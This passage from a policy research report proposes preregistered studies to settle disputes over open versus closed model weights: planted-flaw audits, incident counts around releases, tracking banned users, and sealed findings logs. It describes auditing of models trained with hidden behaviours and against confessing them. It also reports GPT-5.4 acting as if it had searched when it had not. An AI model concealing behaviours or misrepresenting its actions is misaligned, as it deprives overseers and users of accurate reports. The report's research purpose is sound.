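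Those six months may still be valuable. On Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year, a six-month delay would prevent about 50,000 even if nobody used the time to prepare. This is a fair argument for closed control, but it supports delaying as long as possible, which a single company can't do once its competitors publish equally capable models.

Supporters of open weights can reply that a short delay won't produce a vaccine, and that vaccine researchers need good models in the meantime. It is harder to argue that open release favours defenders here, because an attacker could use the model as soon as it came out, while the researchers' work might take years to protect anyone.

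Some defences can be put in place more quickly. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks, which protect against many viruses at once. A few months could be enough to extend these measures, though governments needn't wait for a more dangerous model to start. Open-weight developers can also lengthen their models' lag in biology by filtering virology out of the training data, although anyone with suitable text could undo this with a little further training.

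## Studies that could settle each claim

Much of the evidence on open and closed models comes from cases that someone chose to publish, such as the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's bans. Better studies would mostly need data that companies already hold, and agreement beforehand about what each result would mean.

### One standard for both sides

A study meant to settle a claim should meet six conditions, whichever side makes the claim:

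- It names one outcome, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals per month, instead of "safety" in general.
- It states the counterfactual with which it compares that outcome.
- The claimant publishes a prediction before anyone has seen the data.
- Outsiders can check the data.
- The analyst has no stake in the result.
- The claimant says beforehand which result would make it give way.

This list and the five study designs below are this report's own proposals, but many of their parts resemble earlier work. Özcan and colleagues argue that decisions about openness should rest on demonstrated safety, not ideology or precedent.

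Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a template for naming an outcome in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: the number of harmful events in a given period among a given group exposed to a given risk. They tried it on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, because a few entries covered many users. Anyone who hadn't decided beforehand whether to count entries or conversations could have reported either increase.

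*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration, publishing a study's predictions and plan before collecting the data, "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It lists 29 choices analysts could make differently and finds that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, covers whether the testers registered a plan publicly, what access they had and what claim the test was meant to support.

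The closest precedent from a closed developer is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these counts to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior with real users, and fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates.

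The method predicted GPT-5.4's misbehavior slightly better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, but no better than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst prediction was 21 times too low. It was that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 35.

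OpenAI's study does well on the first three conditions, although the predictions included a correction to the method made after GPT-5.4 came out. It falls short on the others because the conversations are private, the analysts worked for OpenAI, and the company did not commit to acting on any result. Even so, OpenAI made predictions that could fail and published the failures, which few people making claims about open weights have done.

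### Planting flaws and varying the access

A neutral organiser could test whether outsiders need public weights to find flaws by training many models and planting a flaw in most of them. The organiser would assign examiners at random to one of three kinds of access. Some would use only the service that customers get. Others would work on the developer's computers, where they could fine-tune the model and read its internal activity, and they could also question the people who trained it. The rest would download the weights and work unsupervised. Everyone would have the same time and budget, and the organiser would count both the flaws they found and their false alarms.

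If examiners with deep private access do as well as those with the weights, the need for scrutiny is no longer a good argument for releasing weights. If examiners with the weights do clearly better, closed developers should concede that it is a good argument. If customers' access is enough, neither side needs to offer more for scrutiny.

The study would have to be large. Suppose examiners find 40 per cent of flaws with one kind of access and 60 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the organiser needs about 95 searches in each group. Showing that two kinds of access are equally good takes more searches, because a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. If a gap of less than ten percentage points counts as "equally good", each group needs about 430 searches. Human teams could hardly do that many, but AI agents could, and Sheshadri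 and colleagues have already published 56 models suitable for such a study.

Their results also show how such a study could mislead. Their best tool identified the hidden behaviour in 87 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it and had only the milder training against confessing. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. Another tool identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but did worse than chat at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare. An organiser could therefore favour one kind of access by choosing which flaws to plant and how. Both sides should agree beforehand on the mix of flaws and planting methods, which should include methods that neither side's tools were built for.

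*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) is a small study with a related design. GPT-6 Astra used only queries to search for planted flaws in models that make medical predictions. The researchers had flawed and clean models answer in the same form, so that the form couldn't reveal a flaw. They also let the auditor see the weights of two models, but both were clean, so this test can show whether seeing weights causes false alarms but not whether it helps an auditor find flaws.

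Comparing equal groups leaves out one advantage of open weights, which is that more people can look for flaws. If a single team with private access has a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and five outside teams each have a 40 per cent chance, at least one of the five will find it 92 per cent of the time. That assumes the teams' chances are independent, but teams will often miss the same flaws. The organiser should report the teams' combined findings as well as the average per team.

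### Counting incidents before and after a release

Another study could test whether a major open release increases harm. Before the release, researchers would choose a kind of incident that the model should make easier, such as break-ins through recently discovered software flaws. As a control, they would choose a kind that the model should not make easier, such as phone scams with cloned voices. They would count both for six months before and six months after the release. If only break-ins increase, the release is a likely cause. If both increase by the same proportion, the cause is probably something that affects both, such as more thorough reporting.

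Unlike tests of a model's abilities, this design measures the net effect of a release, because the count also reflects any attacks that defenders prevented with the same model.

Chance limits what the count can reveal. Suppose there are 100 incidents a month, or 600 in each six-month period. If incidents are independent, the difference between two such periods will typically be about √(600 + 600), or 35, even when nothing has changed. By the usual standard, a difference has to be 1.96 times as large as that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

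1.96 × √(600 + 600) / 600 ≈ 11 per cent

Random variation could therefore hide any rise below about 11 per cent. The test would detect a true rise of that size only about half the time, and the rise would have to be about 17 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

The control adds some chance variation. If it also has 100 incidents a month, the threshold rises from 11 to 16 per cent, but with 1,000 a month it rises only to about 12 per cent. Incidents also tend to come in groups. If each attacker caused four, the 600 incidents would represent only 150 independent events, and the threshold without a control would double to about 23 per cent.

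The study could not detect a 5 per cent increase in incidents caused by a release. Detecting it would take about 3,100 incidents in each period, or 31 months before the release and 31 months after it, and many other models would come out in that time. The study could miss several such increases in a row, even if they added up to a large one, so researchers should also compare longer periods that span several releases. Supporters of open weights could cite a negative result as a limit on how large the harm was, but not as proof of no harm.

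Existing databases are too small to settle these claims. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents of every kind in October 2025. Only 75 entries in more than ten years involved self-driving vehicles, and those took an average of 170 days to be reported.

Such delays could make a harmless release look beneficial. Suppose 600 incidents happen in each period, and reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 170 days, so most reports come fairly soon and a few come very late. Someone who counts on the last day of the second period will find about 475 incidents from before the release and 230 from after it, and may conclude that the release halved the harm. Researchers have to wait for late reports or correct for the delay, as Abraham and colleagues do.

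News-based databases have other biases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims, notes that they favour novel and emotive stories and can miss technical incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that these databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Its main analysis linked each incident to the company that provided or used the AI system, but not to the maker of the underlying model. To compare open with closed models, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident.

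Researchers would also need to know how widely people use a model, since incidents can increase just because more people use it. For faked images and videos, Abraham and colleagues estimated this from the "stars" that programmers give to eight popular open-source projects on the website GitHub. Stars are public and easy to count, but they are a better measure of programmers' interest than of how much criminals use the projects.

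Official records would be better. Self-driving cars are unusually easy to study because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. The same researchers describe California's law on advanced AI and the New York law that takes effect in 2027 as even narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unsolved problem.

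One harm, AI-generated abuse images, is already common enough for a study to detect changes in it. The Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026. If the images were independent, a rise of more than about 3.5 per cent could be distinguished from chance. They are not independent, because one offender can make hundreds, and the count also depends on how hard analysts search.

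Even with good data, a rise could have causes other than the release. A closed model with similar abilities might come out in the same month. Criminals might also switch from phone scams to break-ins, which would lower the control and exaggerate the effect of the release. Researchers could fix the release and the control in advance so that nobody can choose the most convenient ones afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to do this. It registered its method in March 2026 for models that did not yet exist, along with rules for deciding which ones would qualify.

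### Following banned users

No single company can see where its banned users go. Several closed developers and firms that run open models for customers could send a neutral body coded versions of banned users' payment details, phone numbers and device identifiers. The body would look for matches and return only totals, so no company would learn who used its rivals' services.

The study also needs a comparison group, but companies can't leave dangerous users alone for an experiment. For minor violations, they could decide at random who gets a ban and who gets a warning. They could also compare users whose automated risk scores were just above the threshold for a ban with users whose scores were just below it. These two groups should be similar apart from the ban.

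Suppose companies ban 1,000 people, of whom 300 turn up at another participating service and 700 disappear. Any of the 700 may be running an open model privately, so the share who switched is between 30 and 100 per cent. Suppose also that the safeguards stop half of all harmful users, and that a substitute lets each person who switches do 60 per cent as much harm. The safeguards then prevent 41 per cent of the harm if all 700 gave up, and 20 per cent if they all switched.

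This means the study could show that displacement is high, since every match is a confirmed switch, but not that it is low. If most banned users quickly reappear and get equally good help, closed developers should concede that bans achieve little, but finding few matches would not prove them right. Files from seized or hacked servers, like those that OALABS and Cisco's researchers studied, could show what some of the users the study missed did, though attackers who get caught may be less skilled than the rest.

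Counts of bans can't replace such a study. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) used OpenAI's and Anthropic's published bans in an index of AI incidents, but it had no figures for 2023 and estimated part of 2024. It warns that ban counts depend on how much the companies invest in detection, and that their criteria may change. A company that doubles its monitoring staff may ban twice as many people while misuse stays the same.

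### Timing incident responders

Tse and colleagues write that open models help defenders respond to incidents faster. The sources they cite include Nvidia's announcement of its security alliance and the UK AI Security Institute's study of the capability lag, but neither contains data on response times.

To test the claim, researchers could rebuild real intrusions on isolated networks and ask security teams to contain them. Each team would handle several intrusions under different conditions, in random order: with an open model on its own computers, with a closed model under ordinary safeguards, with a closed model whose safeguards were relaxed for vetted defenders, and with no model. Judges who didn't know which tool a team had used would record how long the team took to find and close every route the attacker had used. Missing a route or shutting down a healthy system would count as an error,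 so that teams gained nothing by rushing.

The most informative comparison is between teams using the open model and teams with vetted access to a closed one. If the vetted teams are just as fast, closed developers should vet more defenders, and supporters of open weights should stop citing defenders' needs as an argument for release. If the teams with the open model are faster, closed developers should accept that their safeguards slow defenders down. The measured time should include the wait for access, because a service that analyses an attack in four hours is little help to a company that waits three days for approval.

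Some teams will switch tools when a closed model refuses to help. The analyst should still count them in their assigned group. This rule, called intention to treat, comes from medical trials, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* applies it to AI. Without it, the study would drop the teams that the safeguards hindered.

The results could overstate how well open models perform if the researchers supply more powerful computers than most victims have. They could also overstate the ability of any model that learned about a famous intrusion from its training data, so the researchers should change the details. Because the study measures only how much the models help defenders, researchers would have to run the same comparison with teams of attackers to judge a release as a whole.

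### Sealing internal findings

Closed developers say their own staff find most serious flaws. Outsiders can't check this now, but a sealed log would help. Whenever staff found a flaw, they would record what it was, how serious it seemed, and when and how they found it. The company would add random data, compute a hash and send the hash to an outside registry, which would record the date. Outside examiners would do the same with their own findings. After an agreed period, a referee would open both logs and match the entries, and the overlap could be used to estimate how many flaws neither group had found.

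The logs would also show how long each flaw stayed open and how long the company waited before telling the people it affected. If outsiders kept finding serious flaws that were missing from the logs, the company should stop claiming that its internal testing is enough. If the logs already contained nearly all the flaws outsiders found, critics should accept that the staff are good at finding flaws, though the company might still be slow to repair them.

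The registry has to be independent, because a company that keeps its own records could change the dates, or prepare several versions and reveal the best one. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of how groups of language models reach agreement, recorded its predictions with dates and hashes before collecting data, but acknowledges that it kept these records locally, not in a third-party registry. Anthropic already publishes hashes for flaws in other people's programs, but this log would cover flaws in a company's own models and safeguards.

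A hash proves that an entry existed, but not that the log is complete. Staff might avoid writing down an embarrassing flaw, or write hundreds of vague entries so that something always matches. The referee should accept an entry only if someone could reproduce the flaw from it. An embedded assessor could pick 30 flaws at random from staff messages and test reports, then look for them in the log. If the company had left out 10 per cent of these flaws, the assessor would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This check would miss any flaw that staff discussed only in person.

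### What each side would have to supply

These studies depend on data that the companies would have to provide.

| Developer | Data | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Safeguard flags, with total requests and the rules in force | Whether attempted misuse is rising | Better detection also produces more flags |
| Closed | Bans, and banned users detected again | A minimum for displacement | It misses people who move to private copies |
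| Closed | False blocks, from a random sample of refusals that outsiders review | The cost to legitimate users | People who stopped asking leave no record |
| Closed | Dated internal findings | What staff knew, and when | Staff may not record everything |
| Open | Tests before release, including tests of altered copies | Which harms to watch after release | Attackers may try harder than the testers |
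| Open | Known derivative models and their downloads | How far the model and its altered versions have spread | Downloads are not the same as use |
| Open | The share of copies in use that have a repair | Whether fixes reach users | Private copies stay invisible |

Open developers would find some of this evidence hard to collect. Miller and colleagues point out that people use open models across the internet, with no central place to gather data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined ten popular model families and found none with a reported method for tracing derivatives. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can remove hidden marks in it. With current methods, tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and these methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents.

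The uptake of repairs is easier to sample. Researchers could find public services that run a particular open model and send each one a harmless question that only the unrepaired version answers wrongly. If 120 of 200 randomly chosen services got it wrong, about 60 per cent of all such services would still have the flaw, give or take seven percentage points. Developers would have to allow such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety testers from legal action.

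Tse and colleagues suggest inferring how people misuse downloaded open-weight models from the abuse that companies see on comparable closed services. This is a reasonable start, but people who choose a private copy to avoid monitoring may have worse intentions than those who stay on a monitored service.

Outsiders can already run one kind of test without private data from either side. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. Anyone could try the same method on an open model, but checking the predictions would be harder, since nobody sees all the conversations people have with their own copies of it.

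### Why rare catastrophes need other methods

None of the five designs can measure the risk of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Planted flaws test only for problems that the organiser thought of. Counting incidents requires hundreds of them. By the 3/*n* rule, even decades without a catastrophe would not rule out a substantial yearly risk. Studies of bans, response times and internal findings also depend on events that happen fairly often.

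Larger samples can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. They suggest testing more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then adjusting the results to correct for this, but that works only if testers can guess where the failure will occur.

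Researchers can instead study the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps with some of those steps, and experts can estimate the rest. Suppose experts expect one serious attempt at a biological attack every two years, with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and trials suggest that a new model would double that chance. The model would add 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 percentage points, to the yearly risk. That is close to the increase Ryan Greenblatt assumed, but splitting the estimate into parts lets other people challenge each number separately.

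Some of the numbers may be little better than guesses. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest figure experts consider plausible is more than 100 times the lowest. If experts put the chance that an attempt succeeds anywhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000, the highest figure is 1,000 times the lowest, too wide a range under this rule. The model's effect on yearly deaths would then be unknown, and quoting the middle of the range would hide this.

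A developer can decide whether to release a model by using a fixed threshold of ability, which doesn't require knowing how many attacks will happen. Before an uplift trial, both sides could agree on how much help to novices would be too much. Supporters of release would have to concede if the trial showed more help than that, and supporters of closed control would have to concede if even the upper end of the trial's plausible range fell below the threshold. A trial that is too small would show neither, so the organisers should calculate the necessary size before they start. They should also test trained biologists.

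Forecasts can help set the threshold. Bengio and colleagues use forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures for AI. Forecasters could also answer related questions that will be settled within a year, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task in the next trial or how soon an open model will match a particular closed one. Organisers could then give more weight to people who beat a simple guess that nothing will change, which OpenAI's own predictions failed to do. Someone who forecasts laboratory results well may still be wrong about pandemics, but others could at least see whether that person's judgement had been reliable on related questions.
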